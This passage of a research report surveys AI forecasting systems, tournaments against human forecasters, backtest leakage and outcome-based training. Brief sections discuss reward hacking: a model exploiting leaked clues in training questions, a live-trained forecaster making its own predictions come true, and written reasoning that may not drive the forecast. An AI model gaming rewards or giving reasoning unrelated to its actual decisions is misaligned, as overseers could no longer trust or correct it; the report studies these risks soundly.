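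Giving the model more time to reason had a more consistent effect. The platform ran eight models in both a standard version and one with more reasoning, and the latter scored higher in all eight comparisons. If extra reasoning made no difference, this would happen once in 256 times, although the comparisons were not fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.56 to 11.32.

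### What bot makers report

After each tournament, Metaculus surveys the bot builders about their methods. For fall 2025 it received 39 responses, 29 of them from prize winners. Metaculus concluded that scaffolding mattered much more once nearly everyone was using a frontier model (one of the most capable available). The five best bots with their own scaffolds scored 5 to 11 points more per question than a simple baseline bot, a lead that Metaculus estimates is equal to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. This probably overstates the benefit of scaffolding, because the estimate is based only on the five best of more than a hundred entrants, and some of their lead will have been luck.

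Rankings also suggest that scaffolds have become more useful, though perhaps only between the second quarter and fall of 2025. Over that period, the best single-prompt bot fell from 2nd of 96 (the top 2%) to 14th of 134 (roughly the top 10%). In spring 2026 it came 18th of 173, which is still roughly the top 10%.

For spring 2026, Metaculus analysed 48 responses and calculated correlations between practices and scores for the 42 bots that had forecast at least 100 questions. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Several of the strongest correlations from the fall had almost disappeared.

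| Practice | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Setting a highest and lowest allowed forecast | 0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 (winners only) | 0.02 |
| Spending more time on development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The two surveys measured scores somewhat differently, but chance is the most likely reason for much of the change. The spring analysis tested 33 features. Even if none had any effect, one or two would be expected to pass the usual significance test, which requires a less than 5% probability of such a result arising by chance. Four passed, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation, at 0.42. Dividing the question into researched sub-questions, the practice closest to Ought's proposal, had a correlation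 of 0.24, which could also be due to chance.

Even a reliable correlation would not show that a practice causes better forecasts, because teams with more money can afford both better models and more elaborate scaffolds. Prize winners were also overrepresented in the sample because they had to complete the survey to receive their prizes. They made up 62% of respondents but only 28% of participants.

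The surveys are therefore most useful as a check on claims from individual systems. Bots that made their forecasts more extreme tended to score lower in spring 2026, though the correlation (−0.30) was not significant. Yet when Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bot forecasts from the first half of 2025, the Brier score on yes/no questions improved by 0.016, a statistically significant gain. Newer models may need less correction, or some bot makers may be correcting too much. Neither study shows which explanation is right.

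### Combining different models

Human forecasters often improve when they discuss their reasoning. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested whether models do too, using 202 resolved questions. Models in groups of three each made a forecast, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others were three copies of one model. In half of the conditions, all three models received the same background information, and in the other half each received different facts.

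The researchers measured log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better. In mixed groups whose members had the same information, discussion reduced log loss from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. Mixed groups whose members had different information improved by a similar amount, but their results varied so much that the change could have been due to chance. Groups of identical models did slightly worse after discussion, but that could also have been due to chance.

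This is weak evidence that discussion helps. The one significant result had a *p*-value of 0.017, and the usual adjustment for four tests would require a value below 0.0125. The experiment also could not show whether models benefit from sharing facts, because the facts it supplied, summarized by a model from Metaculus comments, didn't improve forecasts in the first place. The difference between mixed and identical groups is plausible, though, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes and may only find more support for them in one another's reasoning.

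Combining forecasts from different models can improve accuracy even when the models don't discuss the questions. Peng and colleagues compared 70 automated forecasters in 16 overlapping groups on ForecastBench. In 11 of the groups, they found a pair of weaker forecasters whose weighted average matched or beat the group's strongest member. They set the weights on separate questions, but they searched 1,121 pairs, so some of these results may be partly luck. Adding more models did not reliably help. When Metaculus combined the top bots of spring 2026, the best two together beat the best one, combinations of up to ten did about equally well, and larger combinations did worse.

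### Training a model on outcomes

Unlike the methods described so far, outcome-based training changes the model itself, by rewarding forecasts according to how well they match what happened. Developers do not have to wait for new events, because they can use past events that occurred after the model's training text ends. If that text ends in 2024, they can ask the model about 2025 and score its answers immediately.

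Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used this method to train OpenForecaster, a small model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Existing forecasting questions were too few, and most had yes/no answers. A model with faulty reasoning can get about half of such questions right, and training then reinforces that reasoning. The team therefore had one language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles and another check the questions. A typical question asked who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. About 52,000 of the roughly 745,000 questions passed the checks.

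For each question, the model receives relevant news from at least a month before the resolution date. It writes out its reasoning, names one answer and gives a probability *q* that this answer is right. The score is:

- 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right;
- −*q*² if the answer is wrong.

Suppose the model's answer has a true probability *t* of being right. Its expected score is then *t*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *t*)*q*², which simplifies to 2*tq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* equals *t*, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The expected score is then *t*², so the model also does best by naming the most likely answer.

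This score alone gave the model too little reason to explore hard questions. If its best guess has a 5% chance of being right, the highest expected score is only 0.0025, barely more than the zero it can get by giving any answer and setting *q* to 0. Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse, because that reward didn't depend on *q*. The team therefore combined the two rewards.

The training algorithm has the model answer each question several times and compares the scores. For simplicity, take the score above without the extra reward for accuracy, and suppose that the model answers the Ukraine question four times:

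| Answer | *q* | Score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yulia Svyrydenko (right) | 0.6 | 0.84 | +0.57 |
| Yulia Svyrydenko (right) | 0.3 | 0.51 | +0.24 |
| Denys Shmyhal (wrong) | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Denys Shmyhal (wrong) | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.52 |

The algorithm then makes the model more likely to write texts like those that scored above average and less likely to write texts like the others. This adjustment applies to the entire text, including the reasoning that led to the answer.

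On questions about May to August 2025, OpenForecaster matched much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration. Its calibration also improved on tests unrelated to forecasting, and its long-term predictions contradicted one another less often. When the team left clues to the answers in the training questions, the model got worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for such clues in the wording.

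*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) used a simpler method. A model wrote two rationales for each question, each with a forecast, and the researchers trained it to prefer the one whose forecast came closer to the outcome. Two 14-billion-parameter models became 7–10% more accurate. Copies trained on randomly assigned preferences did not improve in the same way, so the gain came from the information about outcomes. In later work that Chandak and colleagues cite, Turtel's team used the Brier score directly as the reward.

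The forecasting company Mantic trained the largest model in these experiments, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters. Training raised its score on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 to 45.8, up from 38.6, on a scale where spreading probability evenly over all outcomes scores 0. Metaculus reports that this put it level with Gemini 3 Pro, a leading commercial model of the time. Mantic also found the trained model useful when combined with three commercial models, because its errors differed from theirs.

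These results come from questions whose outcomes were already known. Mantic's bot has done well in live tournaments, coming fourth in spring 2026, but it may not have used the trained model. Outcome-based training has so far mostly brought smaller models up to the level of larger ones. Metaculus lists applying the same training to a leading commercial model as an experiment still to be done.

### The case for supervising the process

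Stuhlmüller and Byun, the founders of Elicit, argued for a different approach, process supervision, in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). In process supervision, people divide a task into steps that they understand and supervise those steps directly. Stuhlmüller and Byun placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from this approach to one in which developers optimize a whole system for its final results, whatever happens inside it.

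They argued that the short-term benefit of process supervision is that it works where outcomes are unavailable. Engineers building a space telescope can't launch a thousand of them and keep the designs that work, so they check the calculations and test the components. Forecasts about 2050 can't be scored yet either, so the reasoning behind them has to be checked instead.

Their long-term argument was about safety. A capable system trained on a measure of success may find ways to score well that its developers did not intend, and people who can't follow its steps may not notice. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected outcome-based systems to be hard to replace once established, so they wanted developers to build process-based systems early.

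A forecasting model trained on past events can game its training by exploiting leaked information, as OpenForecaster may have done before the team cleaned its questions. It cannot influence those events, but a model trained on live forecasts could make its own predictions come true if people acted on them. For instance, a widely trusted forecast that a bank will fail could lead customers to withdraw their money and cause the failure, and the training would then reward the forecast as accurate.

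Process supervision has its own weakness because it relies on reviewers to recognize good reasoning. A reviewer who approves a respectable argument that leads to poor predictions will reinforce it, whereas a forecaster trained on outcomes can learn that it predicts poorly. The AIA tests offer a small example, in which a model that read and weighed ten rationales was less accurate than a simple average. When outcomes arrive quickly, training on them corrects mistakes that reviewers share.

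### Ought's expectations about training

Ought was right that waiting for outcomes is too slow, and Chandak and colleagues make the same point about training on current questions. But Ought's 2020 argument overlooked that developers could obtain tens of thousands of outcomes at once by asking a model about recent events it doesn't know about. Ought's expectation therefore failed for events a few months ahead. It still holds for events decades ahead, because OpenForecaster's long-term predictions became more consistent but haven't been shown to be more accurate.

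None of these three training projects used records of how people reason, which Ought had planned to collect through Elicit. The models wrote their own reasoning, and the outcomes determined which reasoning the training reinforced. Chandak and colleagues note that detailed, correct examples of forecasting reasoning are hard to obtain, which is a practical reason to train without them.

Ought's expectation that models trained by imitation would not get far beyond human performance remains untested, because current forecasters start from models that have already had reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Ought's more general view, that progress would require a combination of methods, has held up better. The AIA Forecaster combines a model trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning with a division of labour that people designed. But it mostly has copies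 of the model each attempt the whole question, whereas Ought had imagined breaking the question into a tree of smaller ones.

### Whether outcome rewards leave the reasoning sound

In outcome-based training, the reward depends only on the forecast probability and the actual outcome. If one rationale reaches 60% from a sensible base rate and another reaches 60% by misreading an article, training rewards and reinforces both equally. On a single question, bad reasoning can receive a higher reward than good reasoning, just as an overconfident forecaster can outscore a better one.

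Over thousands of questions, such accidents should mostly cancel out, and arguments that regularly lead to bad forecasts should become rarer. This gives some reason to expect reasoning to improve along with accuracy. But the training reinforces whatever improves the score, which need not be an argument. For example, a model might learn to lower its probability whenever a question asks about a dramatic change. That habit could be accurate on average, even if the reasons the model writes down for a particular question have little effect on its forecast. Xu warns that a coherent record does not ensure that the conclusion follows from the steps before it.

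OpenForecaster's tests measured accuracy, calibration and consistency, none of which shows whether the written argument supports the forecast. To check this, researchers could ask reviewers who do not know the outcomes to look for errors in written arguments from before and after training. If accuracy rose while the number of errors stayed the same, the improvement would have come from something other than the written argument. Developers could also add a reward for sound reasoning, but a person or another model would have to judge it, and training would favour whatever reasoning the judge found convincing.

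## How accurate automated forecasters are: backtests and live contests

Researchers can test an automated forecaster on past events and score it immediately, or enter it in a contest about future events and wait for the outcomes. The first claims that machines had matched the best human forecasters came from tests on past events. Live contests contradicted these claims through mid-2025, when a team of experts still beat a team of bots by a wide margin. By the end of 2026, the difference was too small for the contests to detect, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

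### How a backtest works

A backtest poses a question as of a past date, limits the system to information published before that date, and scores the answer against the known outcome. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives the example of asking, as of 1 July 2026, whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%. The quarter had ended by then, but the Office for National Statistics did not publish its estimate until 13 August, so the system must forecast the figure from information published before July.

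Backtests are fast and can cover thousands of questions at once, while a contest between bots and experts settles about a hundred in a season. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues built an early system that retrieved news articles and prompted a model to reason over them. Its backtested accuracy approached that of human crowds.

Phan and colleagues soon claimed that their system had beaten the crowd. On 177 past Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the platform's users. In *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus gives several reasons to doubt this result. The system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, before the researchers corrected its forecasts with Platt scaling, and they did not apply the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. Halawi tried the system on other questions and could not reproduce the result. Some of the articles the system retrieved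 may also have been published after the events.

### How outcomes leak into a backtest

If a model's training text includes news from after the question's date, the model may remember what happened. Telling it to ignore this knowledge doesn't work well. Metaculus cites a paper, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they did not know the outcome. Careful backtests therefore use only events that happened after the model's training text ends.

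Web search is harder to control. Alur and colleagues describe a question, posed as of July 2024, about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December. An ordinary search for "Google stock price analysis" might return an article reporting that the price had reached $190. This can happen even if developers request only older pages, because publishers update pages and search engines misjudge their dates. Paleka, Goel and colleagues examine such problems in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

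Even a page that hasn't changed since before an event can hint at the outcome if a present-day search engine selected it. For instance, after a little-known politician becomes prime minister, search engines rank old articles about her higher. A model searching for possible candidates then finds her at the top of the results, which suggests that she got the job.

The choice and wording of questions can also give away answers. Chandak and colleagues generated their training questions from news articles, and Wang and colleagues report that over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before editing. The Hindcast benchmark kept only prediction markets where earlier Reddit posts had strongly supported the side that later won. A system that reads those posts will look more skilled than it would on markets where public opinion was wrong.

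Small leaks matter because the differences between good forecasters are small. On one set of questions, a group of superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.1110. If an equally accurate system learned the answers to 3% of those questions and scored zero on them, its average would fall to 0.1077, which is almost the same as the AIA Forecaster's score on that set.

### What the AIA Forecaster's backtests found

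Alur and colleagues compared their system with superforecasters on questions from July 2024 and with market prices on a set from spring 2025. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench, all 498 questions | ForecastBench, 76 market questions | Newer markets, 1,610 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.0753 | 0.1258 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 | 0.0740 | – |
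| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.1221 | 0.1096 | 0.1324 |
| General public (median) | 0.1451 | 0.1035 | – |
| Market price | – | 0.0965 | 0.1106 |

The difference between the system and the superforecasters is well within the margin of error. The system stayed ahead when the team applied Platt scaling to both sides, so the correction alone does not explain its lead. On the 76 market questions, however, the system scored 0.075 only when it was given the market price, and 0.085 without it.

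The newer set was harder. It covered 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, each at five dates, and excluded sports and weather. The market price clearly beat the system. But the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect, since a weighted average of the two scored 0.106, better than either alone. The best weights were about two-thirds for the market and one-third for the system. If the market gave an event 60% and the system gave it 90%, the combined forecast would be about 70%.

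To estimate leakage, the team had a language model inspect the search results, then checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. The model had caught 16 leaks, missed 9, and raised 65 false alarms. The team estimated that 1.65% of search results contained later information. Removing all flagged results changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags raised the score to 0.1166.

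These checks make it unlikely that leakage produced most of the system's accuracy, but they cannot show whether it changed the outcome of the close contest with the superforecasters. The filter missed more than a third of the leaks in the hand-checked sample. The share of affected questions could be much higher than 1.65%, because each forecast draws on many searches. If ten copies of the model together saw fifty results, and leaks occurred independently, the chance of at least one leak would be 56%. Many of those leaks would have no bearing on the answer, but nobody knows how many.

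The team's live test in August 2025 avoided the problem. The system scored 0.100, slightly better than the market price's 0.111, but Alur and colleagues acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to tell which is more accurate.

### A stricter backtest

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, FABench, to control leakage more tightly. It has 287 questions, all dated 1 July 2026, and tests eight models in several conditions. In one condition, a model can search only an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that date, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. Because the archive's own software ranks the results, later events can't affect their order.

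In another condition the model can also search the live web, but a second model first reads each page and withholds it if it contains later information or its date is unclear. The reviewing model is not given the question or the answer, because with the answer it might block a page merely for containing a prediction that turned out to be right. In the web-only runs it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. The team repeated the review on 3,087 pages with more reasoning and found only 14 that the first review had wrongly let through.

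The team reports accuracy as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On FABench, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 54.3 without research and 58.4 with both sources. The latter corresponds to a Brier score of 0.173, where lower is better. The AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 0.1076, but on a different set of questions, so comparing the two gives little evidence about which system is better. Many FABench questions are about whether a statistic will exceed its last published value, which is often close to a coin toss.

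Research improved every model's score, and the archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement. The archive contains nothing published later, so this is good evidence that most of the benefit came from real research. But the benefit may not be general. In an earlier run dated 1 March, which allowed fewer searches, archive access made two of three models slightly worse on one set of questions.

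Fifty-four questions matched contracts on Polymarket, a large prediction market. Six of the eight models had scores ranging from 1.8 points below the market price's score to 2.7 points above it, even though the software blocked prediction-market sites. The market price may have been a weak benchmark, because half of the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket came from markets with less than about $10,400 in total trading, and the price in such a market may reflect the views of only a few people.

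The models also shared many mistakes. On 76 questions, about a quarter of the set, their average score was worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have earned, both with and without research. Research turned bad forecasts into good ones on 41 questions and did the reverse on 11. Some models trusted a specific rumour about a product launch over a newer official statement. Others applied one coin's production timetable to a different coin. In another case, every published estimate of a film's opening revenue was too high, and the models followed them.

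A person overseeing the forecast could catch some of these errors by checking parts of the record. They could open the source and see that the timetable described another coin. But each source about the film was reported accurately, so checking them one at a time would not have shown that they were all wrong.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Since 2024 Metaculus has compared bots with its paid Pro forecasters on questions about the future. About a third of the questions in the spring 2026 bot tournament also went to ten Pros, who had three days to answer and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. Each bot had only the last 90 minutes of the three days and could not see the Pros' forecasts or comments. The bots could, however, use later news than a Pro who answered on the first day and didn't update the forecast.

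Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions the Pros do not answer and puts the top ten in the bot team. This prevents it from choosing bots that got lucky on the questions used for the comparison. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
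| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. A score of −20 means the bots' probability for the actual outcome was typically about 18% lower than the Pros', for example 57% where the Pros said 70%. A score of −1.25 means it was about 1% lower.

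The intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Metaculus ran no such comparison between those two seasons, so it is harder to tell when the improvement happened. The bots had shown no clear progress over the first four seasons, even though the underlying models kept improving.

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Its p-value of 0.935 means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. This does not prove that the teams are equal, since either could be about six points better and still produce this result. The small gain since spring also does not show that bots are still improving relative to Pros.

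A result near zero can hide differences between the teams. In spring the Pros gave the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins on many of the others. The bots did worse than the Pros on yes/no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0) but better on numerical ones (+3.5). There were only 27 numerical and 9 multiple-choice questions, so these differences may not recur.

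Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places in a combined ranking. In summer they took six, including the first four. This comparison somewhat favors the Pros, because they can read each other's forecasts before making their own, while each bot works alone.

Only a small group of top bots matched the Pros. Wilson reports that a team made up of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1, so someone who picks an automated forecaster without checking its record can't assume that it forecasts as well as a Pro. Pros also now use language models, so the contest compares bots with people who have some machine help.

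### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to the public. Metaculus's own bots, with simple scaffolds, came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 in the fall and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. These ranks look less impressive when compared only with entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. In spring 2026 there were only 54 such entrants, and the bot's 33rd place put it in the lower half of that group.

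Specialized bots have done much better. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places.

De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, mainly because they can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For example, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer one question. But he compares the Cup to an exhibition match. Its ranking rewards total points, which favours entrants who can answer every question, and software can do that much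 more easily than a person with a job.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, July 2026) argued that machines had reached the level of the best human forecasters. Alexander reported meeting a founder whose system had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Such stories are weak evidence about accuracy, because founders whose systems lose money have less reason to talk about them. Trading profits also depend on when and how much a system bets.

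The Forecasting Research Institute responded with results from ForecastBench, its continuing benchmark. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated data. The institute's *How Well Can Large Language Models Predict the Future?* gives the example of whether the Philippines will have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will reach a certain level. Entrants forecast before the outcomes exist, so the answers cannot leak.

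The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI Models Have Likely Reached Parity with Superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values from 0.14 to 0.41, with Cassi's the highest). Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list that covers only dataset questions.

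The July result came earlier than many people had expected, but it shows only that the benchmark no longer separates the best systems from the superforecasters. The institute says its results fit parity better than superiority. The earlier forecasts were about when AI would beat the superforecasters on the benchmark. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. Extending the trend up to October 2025 in a straight line had given November 2026, with an interval reaching to January 2028.

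### Whether the human baseline is fair

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the comparison uses old human forecasts. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters had answered the questions once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved, while some AI entries had up to 3,076 questions from other rounds. Since the people and machines answered different questions, the institute has to adjust for difficulty.

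For market questions in the main ranking, the adjustment subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The institute then adds the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the result to a Brier Index:

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6

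Cassi's adjusted score of −0.0220 gives 76.6 by the same method. The superforecasters' published index was 80.3 in April. It later fell, although their forecasts had not changed, because the questions added since then were harder for the market. Comparing a new AI score with the human score from April would therefore make the AI look worse than it is. Comparing scores published on the same day avoids this.

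The adjustment would still be unfair if the market were easier to beat on some kinds of questions and the two sides answered different mixes of them. Dominus tested this by reweighting the human results to match the full pool. The superforecasters' score changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the mix of questions does not explain the result. The test cannot show how well superforecasters would do today, with two more years of experience and better research tools. The institute scheduled a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 to address this.

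In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Discussion and updating are central to their usual method, and experiments in the ACE tournament showed that teams outperformed individuals. The benchmark uses the median forecast of several superforecasters on each question, about eight on average, which captures the benefit of averaging but not what they could learn from discussion.

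Metaculus's contest answers much of both objections. Its Pros forecast the same questions as the bots in the same season, and could discuss them. Good Judgment cited Metaculus in July 2026 as evidence that people still led "by a large margin", which was true of the results available then. The spring and summer results, published in September and December, do not support that claim. The contest still doesn't test updating, because Metaculus scores each forecast when its question closes after three days. A person who follows a question for months might do better than one who answers once, and so might a bot.

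### Market prices and the number of entrants

On market questions, ForecastBench shows every forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system could score well by copying that price. The institute found that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices shown.

Dominus calculated the index a forecaster would get by always repeating the price shown. On questions where both prices were available, the price shown had a Brier score 0.0076 higher than the price on the due date, which gives an index of about 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)), or 70.9. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than this. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 when they received the price. Without it they scored 51.5, little better than always answering 50%.

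The superforecasters received the market price too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right", so the comparison between people and machines is fair in this respect. But it measures how much each adds to a market price, which may be a poor guide to how they would do on a company's internal question with no market. FABench and the AIA Forecaster's live test are more informative here because both withheld prices from the systems. The systems roughly matched the market in both.

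When hundreds of systems compete, some will do well by luck. Dominus tested 527 entries against the price they had been given and found 442 significantly worse. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better, and Dominus estimates that chance alone would produce about two such results.

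Dominus argues that these two results still deserve attention, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human baseline from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute highlighted because it was already at the top of the leaderboard. Many of the forecasts that put it there were probably also in Dominus's data. Questions that resolve after July would give a cleaner test.

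The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward. According to Good Judgment, the system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices, while the superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, compared with the low 90s for the market and below 90% for the system. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but that is one forecast, and it holds only about eight scheduled meetings a year, so the sample is small.

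### Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about geopolitics

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple software. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance that no forecaster could foresee, and that skilled people are already close to the best accuracy possible.

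The results so far are consistent with this prediction. No contest has shown bots clearly beating the best people. We would expect a tie if both were near the limit, but also for a while if bots were improving steadily and about to overtake people. The bots were 20 points behind the Pros in mid-2025, and the summer 2026 result is too imprecise to show whether they have stopped gaining.

The argument about irreducible error also holds only if people are near the limit of possible accuracy, and some evidence suggests they were not in 2024. Platt scaling alone made the superforecasters' forecasts more accurate, and the AIA Forecaster's backtest score was slightly better still. But these improvements were small, and most of the questions were not about geopolitics.

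Geopolitical questions may be harder for machines than the average question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes superforecasters who thought that AI had an advantage on weather, sports and finance because it could process so much data, and that it struggled where data were sparse. In FABench, research helped little or made forecasts worse on geopolitical questions, possibly because the news about them was mostly commentary and competing predictions. FABench had only 15 such questions, and no trained people answered them for comparison.

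Testing the prediction would require people and bots to forecast the same geopolitical questions, and many more than the contests have used so far. If results varied from question to question as much as they did in the spring 2026 contest, measuring the average difference to within two points would take about 325 questions. The test would also require a definition of "meaningfully". A two-point lead means giving the actual outcome a probability of 71.4% instead of 70%, which would change few decisions. But a bot that only matches a Pro can still be much more useful if it answers in minutes at a fraction of the cost.

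## Forecasts that cannot soon be scored: consistency tests and simulated worlds

Contests use questions that settle within weeks or months. People making decisions often need other kinds of forecast, such as what would happen under each of two options when they can choose only one, or what the world will look like in 2050. Researchers can't soon score such forecasts against outcomes, so they check whether a forecaster's answers contradict one another, or ask the forecaster about simulated worlds that researchers can run many times.

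### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of whether the US economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. A voter probably wants to know whether a Democratic win would make the economy worse, which requires a causal forecast. The two forecasts can differ because a bad economy in 2026 could both help the Democrats win and last into 2027.

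Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is already bad at the time of the election. If it is, the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning; if not, they have a 40% chance. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 70% if it was already bad and 20% if it wasn't. The chance of a bad economy given a Democratic win is then:

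(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.32 / 0.60 ≈ 53%

The same calculation for a Republican win gives 32.5%. A Democratic win seems to raise the risk by about 21 percentage points, although the election has no effect on the economy in this example. Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the conditional probability and P(Y | do(X)) for the causal one, where "do" means that someone makes X happen, regardless of what would otherwise have caused it.

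Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a forecaster could build a causal forecast from conditional ones. In this example, the forecaster would ask separately about an economy that is already bad and one that is already good, and would find that the winner makes no difference in either case. Ten yes/no background factors produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for software. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The result depends on which factors the forecaster lists. Omitting a common cause leaves the bias in place, and holding constant something the election itself would change, such as tax rates, removes part of the effect the forecaster wants to measure.

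Prediction markets offer few conditional questions, partly because they have to refund every bet if the condition fails. Automated forecasters can answer them at any time. According to the guide *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* from the company FutureSearch, its system forecasts what happens if the condition holds and if it fails together, so that the two forecasts stay compatible.

There is little evidence about how accurate these answers are. Alexander reports, without giving figures, that in about late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions in November 2026. The institute is preparing a benchmark to measure this.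 For now, the most detailed results come from simulations.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI itself can be scored sooner, and most of the recent ones underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. It would have worked fairly well to allow six to 18 months for what they expected within six.

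Alexander says automated forecasters have made the same mistake. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the seven famous Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, so this case alone proves little. A long list of similar misses is stronger evidence, but not as strong as its length suggests, because the misses may share a cause. If the underlying models improve faster than expected, forecasts of AI progress in mathematics, programming and forecasting will all be too slow. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubted that AI was a special problem for forecasters.

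*AI 2027*, a well-known and detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027, included many measurable predictions and overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. Forecasters with good records on elections and forecasters who follow AI closely have both misjudged the pace of AI progress.

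### How contradictory forecasts lose money

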